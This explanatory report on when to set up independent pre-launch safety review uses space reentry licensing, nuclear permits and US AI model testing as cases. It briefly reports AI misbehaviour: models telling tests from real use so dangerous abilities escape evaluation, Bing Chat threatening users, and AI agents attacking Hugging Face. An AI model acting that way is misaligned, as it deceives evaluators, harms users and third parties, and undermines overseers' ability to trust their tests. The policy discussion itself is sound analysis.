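# When to set up safety review before a new technology is launched

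## What is a pre-launch safety review, and what is disputed about its timing?

A pre-launch safety review is an examination of a project's safety that is meant to be finished before the project goes ahead. The United States requires such reviews for nuclear reactors and commercial rockets, and companies and officials now disagree about whether to require them for the most capable AI models. Much of the argument is about when to set up an independent reviewer. Some people would wait until a project carries a realistic risk, while others would start earlier because there may be no time left by then.

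The return of one small spacecraft illustrates how a safety review works and how its timing can go wrong. In June 2023 the American company Varda Space Industries sent a capsule into orbit to make pharmaceuticals in near-weightlessness and bring them back to Earth. A company needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation agency, both to launch a rocket and to bring a vehicle back through the atmosphere. Varda's capsule went up with permission to launch, but the company did not yet have permission to bring it back. On 6 September the FAA rejected Varda's application for the return because the company "did not demonstrate compliance with the regulatory requirements", according to an FAA statement that Boing Boing (2023) reprinted. The capsule stayed in orbit for months longer than planned. The FAA granted the licence in February 2024, SpaceNews (2024)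 reported, and the capsule landed safely in Utah a week later.

Varda had broken no rule. The FAA had given it written permission to launch, and Kelvin Coleman, then the head of the agency's space office, said that the company was on a tight schedule and so the agency let it go "at risk". Two months after the landing, the agency changed its practice, giving notice in *Launch of a Reentry Vehicle as a Payload* (2024) that it will generally refuse to authorise the launch of such a capsule unless the operator already holds permission to bring it back. The agency reasons that a capsule built to survive the fall will almost certainly hit the ground somewhere, with or without permission, and that nobody can clear the airspace beneath it if it comes down at random. Once the capsule is in orbit, the operator has few options left, because the capsule may lack the propellant to move to a different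 landing site or to climb to a high orbit where it could stay.

The agency's review is fairly narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists five parts: public safety, national security and foreign policy, the cargo, the operator's ability to pay for damage, and the environment. The agency leaves it to the company to judge whether the mission will succeed. For a controlled return, the safety limit is one expected casualty per ten thousand identical returns.

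By law, the agency must approve or deny an application within 180 days of accepting it, though it can pause this period while it waits for missing information. It can refuse a licence, or suspend or revoke one it has already granted. It can also fine an operator up to $100,000 for a violation, and each further day the violation continues counts as a new violation.

### Who counts as independent, and what counts as launch

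An independent reviewer is a person or body that does not answer to the developer and does not gain from the launch. The FAA's space office clearly meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second. The law that requires the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent, to protect the public also requires it to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches. The government is also a large customer; launches of its satellites brought in 22% of the world's launch revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. These interests do not make the office's safety findings wrong, but they show that independence is a matter of degree and that an official body can have a stake in a launch without owning any part of it.

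There are similar doubts about the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, which was known as CAISI until it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. More money would help, since the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The problem is clearer with private evaluation firms, which are hardly independent of AI developers because the developers can limit what the firms see or choose not to use them at all.

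In this report, launch means the step after which a project can affect outsiders, even if harm could occur only later. Varda's capsule could have hurt someone on the ground only during its descent, but liftoff counts as the launch because the capsule was then bound to come down. For an AI model, the step is harder to identify. It might be training, the developer's use of the model in its own work, or public release.

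### Advice, testing and licensing

Reviewers differ greatly in what they can do about a bad finding, though all their work is called "review". A new reactor project in Wyoming involves two of the possible roles, advising and deciding. TerraPower, an American company, wants to run a 345-megawatt plant at Kemmerer that uses liquid sodium as its coolant. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluated the design's safety. A separate advisory committee independently reviewed the novel features and sent its results to the commissioners in November 2025 (NRC, 2025). The commissioners can decide against the committee's advice.

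The NRC's commissioners hold a licensing power. TerraPower could not build without their consent, and the agency could issue the permit only after finding that it would not harm national security or public health and safety, according to an NRC notice (2026). Under licensing, the developer has to make the case for approval and cannot proceed until it does, so a developer that fails has to wait, as Varda did.

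Mandatory testing without a veto lies between advice on request and a review that can block release. The developer must submit the product for testing but still decides whether to launch it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called in June 2026 for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, along with independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. A duty to submit a model would not by itself let CAISI refuse the release.

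A test of this kind influences developers mainly through what happens to the results. The AP compares it to car testing, in which the government crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. CAISSI, by contrast, has stopped publishing its reports. A developer has much less reason to worry about a bad result if the tester can neither block a launch nor tell the public what it found.

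In June 2026, the US government adopted an arrangement for AI that is weaker than mandatory testing. Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. This part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a compulsory licence or permit. Some officials had earlier likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The FDA must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States, so the comparison implied a power to block releases that the order does not give the government.

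### Three dates that are easy to confuse

"When should there be a safety review?" sounds like one question. It has at least three dates in it:

- **Creation:** the day the reviewing body comes into existence.
- **Power:** the day it can demand information or block a launch.
- **The gate:** the day by which a given project must pass through it.

In Varda's case, the only problem was the timing of the review. An agency with the legal power to refuse already existed. The basic law dates from 1984, and the agency had been licensing commercial launches since 1989. But it let the capsule reach orbit before deciding whether to approve its return. The 2024 notice moved that decision to before launch, without creating a new agency.

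The United States has created a body to test AI models but has not given it the power to block their release. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it see models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements. Participation is voluntary, and no model has to pass a federal review before launch.

A project can also go through more than one review. TerraPower applied for its construction permit in March 2024, and the NRC issued it on 9 March 2026. In their order, the commissioners stressed that the permit "does not constitute approval of the design", Power Magazine reported. The company needs a separate operating licence to run the plant and plans to apply for it in 2027 or early 2028, according to WyoFile. The first review takes place while the site is still cheap to abandon, and the second when there is a finished design to examine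 but before the reactor can run.

Some positions that sound contradictory are consistent once the date for founding a reviewing body is separated from the date when projects must go through review. Someone can want a body now, with staff who study the technology and perhaps a right to ask for documents, and still want no project to go through review until it meets a stated condition, or threshold. The 2026 executive order sets such a threshold, though only for a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on classified tests of their ability in cyberattack and defence. Someone else might favour a strict licence with a full veto but see no reason to found the licensing body before the first dangerous project is in sight. Calling either person a supporter of "early" or "late" review leaves out most of what they think.

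### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known explanation of why timing is hard comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of technology David Collingridge. He argued that people can avoid a technology's bad effects only if they know about them and are able to change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. The writer Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and costly.

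The effects of a young technology are hard to predict because it is still changing, and many of them appear only after people have built it into products and used those products on a large scale, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. Later, the technology is hard to undo because the businesses and habits that have formed around it would have to be undone too.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the rest of the book. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could correct later, by keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few huge ones, so that a mistake in one place would not commit everybody to it. He did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling add that knowledge of similar past decisions can help people avoid big mistakes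 even before anyone knows how the particular technology will behave.

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) describe two ways to deal with the timing problem. One is to make regulation flexible enough to change as evidence comes in. The other, which they pursue themselves, is to get some of the evidence early by running experiments about technologies that do not exist yet. Starting in 2016, they and others asked people how a self-driving car should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash, and one of these studies collected over 40 million decisions. Such studies collect data about what people want from the cars, but they can't show how often the cars will crash. The researchers also concede that people may be bad at predicting how they would react to something unfamiliar.

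The dilemma is about whole technologies and their effects on society. A safety reviewer usually assesses a single project, such as one capsule, reactor or model, where the dilemma can be much milder. The FAA could have estimated the danger from Varda's capsule before liftoff, without waiting for an accident. By waiting, it lost room to act on that information. The problem is harder for a truly new kind of project, because the reviewer may not know what to measure.

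Setting up a review body before giving it power also eases some of the disagreement about timing. A body that only studies a technology and asks questions can help fill the gaps in knowledge without yet restricting anyone. It might not keep to that limited role, however.

### Liability, and the two positions

A society can also rely on liability, which lets a developer launch without permission but makes it pay if something goes wrong. Injured people can sue after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make the developer careful beforehand. Review happens before anyone is hurt, so it has to rely on a forecast. A court can look at what actually happened, but it can't undo an injury or collect more money than the developer and its insurers have. Economists have compared review and liability formally.

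A government can use both at once. Besides passing the safety review, an American launch operator must show, through insurance or other means, that it can pay for the largest loss the FAA reasonably expects the operation to cause. The FAA (2024) issued Varda's licence with a separate order on this requirement.

One of the two views in the dispute over timing is that nobody should create an independent review body until a particular project carries a realistic risk, meaning that the project could cause serious harm by a route that informed people find plausible. Supporters of this view say that a reviewer appointed earlier adds cost and delay and has nothing definite to examine.

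The other view is that the review body must already exist and be competent when such a project appears. Supporters of this view fear that the lead time, from the decision to create a reviewer until it can do competent work, will be longer than the time left before launch.

Both sides can agree that a plainly harmless project should not have to wait for permission. They disagree about when to create a review body and how much power it should have while it has little to review.

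## Why wait until a project poses a realistic risk?

The case for waiting is scattered over more than twenty years of emails, interviews and policy papers. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Present projects cannot do serious harm.
2. Reviewers cannot examine a danger whose form nobody knows yet.
3. Rules written early harden around wrong guesses.
4. Review costs time and favours large firms, which can best afford it.
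5. When a real danger comes into view, there will be enough warning to act.

Supporters conclude that the independent reviewer can wait.

The case for waiting depends mostly on its last premise, that there will be enough warning to set up a reviewer before the danger arrives. The other premises, that early reviewers know too little, that early rules become hard to change and that review causes delay, are reasons not to start early, but they don't make it safe to start late. If a reviewer takes two years to set up and the danger becomes apparent only six months ahead, society faces it for a year and a half without a reviewer. At least one of the other three premises must also be true, since otherwise waiting would have no benefit.

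Safety review can be worth setting up even while present projects are harmless. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) conceded that the AI models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety. They still called for safety standards and a register of the most capable models, and considered licences, because they thought dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly in the next generation.

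### Early statements about AI

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted governments to regulate AI and thought that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, but he thought 2003 was too soon. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message to a mailing list, he wrote that with "nothing approaching real intelligence, regulation would be counter-productive". He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and thought it would take years or decades more for machines to far surpass people. In the meantime, he expected the machines to start surprising the public, and frightened voters to push politicians to act. He also thought that an open society had enough whistleblowers to expose a secret project before long.

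Hibbard wrote that regulation would be too late if the change came too fast for the public and the government to react. He said less about the time it takes to build a regulator. He proposed starting when some project made a breakthrough, but a government that only begins hiring then has no competent reviewers yet.

A year earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) had asked how to give a machine good values. He expected to understand the matter much better once there were "subhuman but still moderately intelligent" systems to experiment with, and he thought firm claims about the right method would be out of place until then. He was writing about ethics and did not discuss review boards. He was also unsure that progress would be slow. He found it plausible that a machine could rewrite its own code and rapidly become more intelligent, and he reported guesses for how long this would take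 that ranged from minutes to years. In a later post, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he expected a "somewhat gradual" path to human-level machines and again recommended studying the early ones empirically.

Andrew Ng made the best-known remark in this debate in 2015, when he was building AI systems at the Chinese search company Baidu. He told an interviewer for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no "realistic path" from current work to the danger people feared, and that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* reproduces a longer version, in which he allowed that overpopulation might be a pressing problem there in hundreds of years but said that working on it now was "just not productive". The remark was about how a researcher should spend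 his time. By March 2016 he was applying the comparison to worrying about killer robots in general, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). In 2023 he was advising governments to be careful about regulating AI before they understood it better, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI pioneer cautions against regulating AI without understanding it* (2023).

Ng has since changed his mind about the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, wrote that "this time round, there is actually a legitimate risk", because attackers might find flaws before defenders had the resources to fix them. He called it helpful and reasonable for developers to share models with the government voluntarily.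 He still dismisses talk of extinction, which in October 2026 he called a tactic for attracting investors and shutting out free competitors, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). Asked about an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the code-hosting platform Hugging Face, he described it as a set of engineering problems, and said that engineers had made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. His description of aviation is fair, but it omits the regulators who must certify an airliner before it carries passengers.

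Yann LeCun has changed his view less. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the Financial Times that it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone could design a system that learned as well as a cat, and that regulating AI research would be counterproductive. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and a 2026 article by Forlini is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. In Seoul that October, he said that AI was not smart enough to control humanity and was advancing gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear. Park Ji-eun of Korea's iNews24 (2026) also quotes him as saying that, given suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Someone would have to write those standards and check that developers met them.

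Even if LeCun is entirely right about extinction, the first premise could still be false, because a wave of attacks on hospitals or power grids would also be serious harm. One of the premise's best-known defenders no longer holds it, at least for cyberattacks.

### Who opposes review, and who wants evidence first

People who now argue for waiting want rather different things. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute in Washington, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. *Radical Optionality* describes the government's role under this position as enforcing existing laws and encouraging "soft law", such as voluntary standards. The idea is that much of a reviewer's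 work can be done without a reviewer. A study from the R Street Institute (2023) credits professional and nongovernmental bodies with developing ethical norms for AI and drawing attention to its risks. Under this view, review before launch is the exception, though the concrete, near-term threat for which Thierer makes an exception is quite close to a realistic risk.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new policy to rest on evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger that a new technology adds to what existing technology already allows. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he would keep existing rules for computer systems until researchers understand what AI adds. He cites internet worms as a danger new enough to need a new policy. His example of a false alarm is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that many people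 considered too dangerous to release. Far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that forecasts of doom often came with little or no data.

The standard is sensible, but a project can meet it. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but that is weak evidence about the risk of a model that finds software flaws much better than earlier ones did. Casado also doesn't say who should measure marginal risk, and a developer measuring its own product's risk has an obvious interest in the result.

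*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, sets a similar standard, but only for some policies. If policymakers pursue "highly committal" measures, it says, the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It also calls for a plan that matches policy responses to different conditions in advance and, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for a registry, model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring. These sound more like tasks for an early reviewer than arguments against having one, although Bommasani and his co-authors did not specify what part regulators should play. Casper and colleagues object that too high a standard makes evidence harder to gather. They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose,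 so Ng's complaint about commercial motives applies to more than one side.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest recent case for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and they regard a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals as a "speculative" risk, meaning that research could show the true risk is nil. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or one, and further measurement could settle which. The yearly chance of nuclear war is different, since more observation is unlikely to remove the doubt.

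Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which counts against requiring a licence to build AI models. But they think the state should spend money on learning more about the risks, and they recommend more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and a duty to report incidents. They would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb a shock and recover, than try to keep powerful models in a few hands.

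Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that measures need the strongest justification when they restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burden companies for what other people do with their products, or bypass the normal process of lawmaking. The essay rates voluntary government testing before release as fairly mild by these criteria and says it could give defenders time to prepare.

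Thierer would keep reviewers away from most projects, and Casado would hold back new rules. Bommasani's group and the two Princeton authors object mainly to early commitments and would welcome early investigation. People who doubt the danger of superintelligence can also support safety review. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the fear of a machine takeover a science-fiction trope, yet considers it a priority to develop independent expertise "to monitor, test, and approve" the more powerful systems.

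### How well the premises hold up

Reviewers do struggle with unknown dangers, because nobody can set a pass mark for a harm that nobody has described. Narayanan and Kapoor think that acting before harm occurs suits AI poorly because the risks are so hard to establish before people use a product. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, says that laboratory tests can reveal only so much about a technology that people will use in many different places. Government approval would create "a false sense of security", he said in a news report on the website of the advocacy group Encode.

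These objections count against pre-launch approval whenever it is introduced, so they are hardly arguments for waiting. A general-purpose model is no easier to test in a laboratory after a realistic risk appears. Only Goertzel's point is about timing, and it is also a reason to start early, because if people learn what to look for by experimenting on early systems, a reviewer who starts late also starts learning late.

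The claim that early rules become hard to change has better support. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation might "prematurely freeze" business models and product categories. One of their examples is a law that labels whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. Within one field, an AI system might decide who gets benefits or only read scanned forms, so the label fits some tasks and not others, and there is no reason to expect it to fit new ones. Another example is a law that divides decisions into automated and not automated, which gives a company no credit for inventing a better way for people to supervise machines. As with technology in Collingridge's dilemma, businesses adapt to a rule and it becomes harder to change.

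Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser reply, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), that people who make this argument assume lawmakers get only one chance to regulate AI. Lawmakers can change a rule as they learn more, and in a fast-moving field they should expect to, though it isn't always easy. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. Correction can be quick when an agency already exists and the rule is narrow, as when the FAA changed its practice on returning capsules two months after Varda's landed. The risk that rules will become hard to change is therefore a good reason to keep early rules few and easy to amend. It is a much weaker reason to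 have no reviewer, since a reviewer that writes no rules creates little that would be hard to change later.

Safety review can put a developer at a disadvantage by delaying its launch. An early plan for the 2026 executive order on AI involved giving the government access to a model 90 days before release, and Lawfare observed that a developer who took part would ship later than one who did not. Safety rules can also be out of proportion to the risk. Ng points out that many US states require hundreds of hours of training for a licence to braid hair commercially, in order to prevent a very small risk of infection. Review is also harder for start-ups, which, unlike large firms, can't spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many customers.

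In a statement to a US Senate forum, Ng suggested a partial remedy: make duties grow with the number of people a product reaches. A start-up with 100 users would face few duties, and a company with 100 million could afford to comply. The idea works better after release than before it. An unreleased model has no public users, and even a small company could build a dangerous model, so a rule for pre-launch review would have to depend on what the model can do.

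Waiting until a project poses a realistic risk works only if there is some warning first. Narayanan and Kapoor give the most careful argument for expecting one. They argue that organisations do not hand important decisions to an untried machine, and that a system that interpreted instructions too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. For example, a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

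This is a good argument about accidents in ordinary use. It does not cover deliberate misuse, as the same authors acknowledge in their later essay, because an attacker does not have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, a dangerous capability could become widely available within months of first being seen. The gradual progress LeCun describes would not help much, because a capability can improve steadily for years and still reach a dangerous level before a government can hire and train reviewers.

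The response to Mythos shows that a government can expand a safety review quickly when a reviewer already exists. Anthropic announced the model's abilities in April 2026, and the White House issued its order on 2 June. CAISI already had testing agreements with developers. The order mostly extended that practice to more agencies, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. This gives some encouragement to people who would wait, but it is poor evidence that a government could set up a new reviewer in two months.

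### A small standing body, and what might become of it

The problems of hardening and cost would come almost entirely from rules, waiting periods and vetoes, which a body that only studies and advises doesn't need. It could start with a few dozen specialists. They would be learning what to look for, which would also partly answer the objection about unknown dangers.

*Radical Optionality* makes a version of this reply for AI. It starts from the real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years and from deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do. Governments will exercise some oversight over a technology that important to national security anyway, so it makes sense to build the capacity to handle a wide range of outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, suggests an even lighter first step in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative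 AI Governance* (2026), which treats a register of frontier models as infrastructure that a government can build before it settles the substantive rules. With a register, officials would at least know which projects exist.

Experience with CAISI suggests that a reviewer without a veto places little burden on developers. CSIS doubted that the June order would much change how developers dealt with the government. But the evidence comes from some of the richest companies in the industry and covers a short period.

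Opponents answer that the body will grow. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in 2026 that government chokepoints "expand if left unchecked". *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that the center's Kristian Stout welcomed the voluntary order. But he feared that its classified benchmarks could in practice become a test that developers must pass, which would favour established firms and give future administrations leverage over developers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask anyone who wants stronger intervention to state in advance where it would stop.

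Events soon gave this worry some substance. The order expressly created no licence, yet ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos. The Center for American Progress argues that this and other steps together amount to "a de facto licensing regime". It is less clear that a small reviewer was to blame, because governments had long applied export controls to other sensitive goods, and the department could have applied them to Mythos even if CAISI had never existed. A sufficiently alarmed government will probably use whatever power it has, and without a competent reviewer it would do so with less information.

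Governments can also weaken bodies of this kind. Liu (2026) recounts in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, moved its focus from safety to security and rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight. Within about a year and a half, the same administration had gone on to set up the first federal review framework for frontier models. Such bodies can grow, but politics drives that growth at least as much as any tendency within the bodies themselves.

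The other worry is that an early reviewer would have too little to do. Able engineers want hard problems, and other employers pay them more. A body that waits ten years for its first serious case might keep its budget but lose the people who could have handled that case, and its existence might persuade everyone else that somebody competent was watching. When Hibbard wanted to show that governments can employ brilliant people, he named the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and those searching for cures for diseases, all of whom had urgent work. This objection is strong for a technology that has not yet been built. It is weaker for AI, because developers already send models to the federal centre, and Lawfare questioned whether the centre had the resources to review them all in time.

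## Why set up review before the risk is visible?

Supporters of early review need to show only that waiting for a visible danger is likely to go wrong, not that any present project is dangerous. They give five reasons. A competent reviewer takes time to build. People may never agree that the danger has arrived. The developer knows most about the risk and gains by playing it down. The evidence may never exist unless somebody has a duty to test and report. Finally, some harms are permanent, so a review set up after the first accident could not undo them. Most of these reasons support setting up a body early to gather information. Only the permanence of some harms is a strong reason to give a reviewer the power to block a launch early on.

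### A reviewer takes time to build

Anderljung and colleagues describe drawing out a new AI model's capabilities as something of an "art" that takes experience with the latest models, so a new reviewer can't just run a standard test. Reviewers also need enough access, money and time, because a shallow audit can falsely reassure people. Staff who know much less than the companies they examine may end up relying on those companies' judgement.

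The methods are unsettled too. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that the results depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. A team that starts work when the danger appears has to learn all this within months, or less. Anderljung's group recount that in February 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA only with researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted it on several public websites.

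One argument for waiting is that a government can ask a company to hold back a model, which takes far less time than founding an agency. In summer 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at first, so that it could assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI did so and released the model to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Starting early can also waste effort. Some governments tied their rules to the amount of computing power used to train a model, and developers then found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer.

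Extra time helps only if somebody can use it to assess the risk, though. The United States already had a testing centre in 2026. Without one, officials would have had no test results to help them decide whether to lift the restriction. How early to start depends on how long it takes to build a competent team, and the AI institutes founded since 2023 give some idea of that. The need for skilled people is a reason to set up a review body early, but it does little to settle how much power that body should have while its staff are still learning.

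### Why there may be no fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. He was writing about when researchers should start working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He did not discuss review bodies, but his argument applies to anyone who plans to wait until the danger is plain.

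Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that all is well.

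Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm gets people out of a building because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire. He expects no event to give people the same shared signal to act on AGI.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that even the people closest to a technology have misjudged how near it was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. If the people doing the work could be so wrong, people further from it will do worse. Experts also tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with present tools, even though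 those tools can improve quickly. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.

He also doubted that confident forecasts rested on a real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. He got two hesitant answers. One was that machines would not reach 80 or 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Machines then scored 50 to 60%, and within months researchers had reported up to 70%. He also cited a survey in which one group of researchers gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task within 44 years, while another group, asked about every occupation, gave even odds within 121 years. Readers pointed out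 in the comments that the second group had first answered questions about several single occupations, which may explain much of the gap.

Yudkowsky thinks there will be warning signs, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many people concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. He took it more seriously when the program AlphaGo later won at the board game Go, but he conceded that anybody could say Go was also easier than they had thought.

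Katja Grace (2021), who led the survey, doubts that alarms work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and the people who had company still stayed in their seats. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks people usually respond to danger through a slow build-up of evidence and argument, helped by a few who are willing to risk embarrassment by speaking first. She admits that this process isn't obviously good enough for AI. A summary posted with her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, adds that climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all caused much concern and caution without any single moment when worrying became acceptable.

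Later events fit Grace's account fairly well for particular dangers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns were "only theoretical until this year". After Anthropic announced Mythos, Andrew Ng accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks were a legitimate risk. But Yann LeCun remains as unworried as ever about the broader risk that AI could escape human control. Yudkowsky predicted this kind of disagreement.

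A harder objection is that the fire alarm argument gives no way to decide when review should start. If a technology looks equally distant until just before it arrives, the argument would have justified a review body for AGI in 1960, and that body would have sat idle for half a century. The Wright and Fermi examples also involve technologies that did arrive. Fusion power has seemed a few decades away since the 1950s, and so far its doubters have been right. The argument therefore shows that experts' failure to see a technology coming is weak reassurance, but not that a reviewer is worth its cost in a given year.

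If we can't tell whether danger is near, we have a reason to choose the warning sign in advance. *Beyond fire alarms* suggests building alarms, and one of Yudkowsky's readers proposed asking researchers now what would alarm them, so that others could hold them to it later. Someone then has to watch for the sign, which a small body could do. But this uncertainty doesn't by itself justify a veto, because it isn't evidence against any particular launch.

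### The developer knows most and has reasons to say little

Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how a model did in their own tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Outsiders can't easily check by building a copy, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues point out that the companies also have in-house models more capable than any the public can use.

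Some of this secrecy protects legitimate business interests. But a company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and when something goes wrong the harm often falls on people who never bought the product. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives an example from self-driving cars. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious next to its competitors.

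A developer may even avoid finding out about a risk. Casper and colleagues quote ordinary legal advice warning companies about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer can later show the email to a jury. Ford had lost a well-known case of this kind, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, by 1981. They also note that when Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it. Other developers could have learned from such a report.

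Developers do sometimes report bad news. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation also gives developers some reason to be careful. People who would wait to set up review can add that a developer's motives are much the same before and after a risk appears, so concerns about those motives support having an independent reviewer but don't settle when review should start.

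Outsiders often can't see a risk until the developer tells them about it, so a rule that review starts when the risk is visible lets the developer decide when to start it. The companies that disclosed risks in 2025 did so voluntarily. A duty to disclose and legal protection for whistleblowers would fix most of this without requiring a power to stop a launch, provided that whoever receives the information understands it.

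### Evidence that nobody collects

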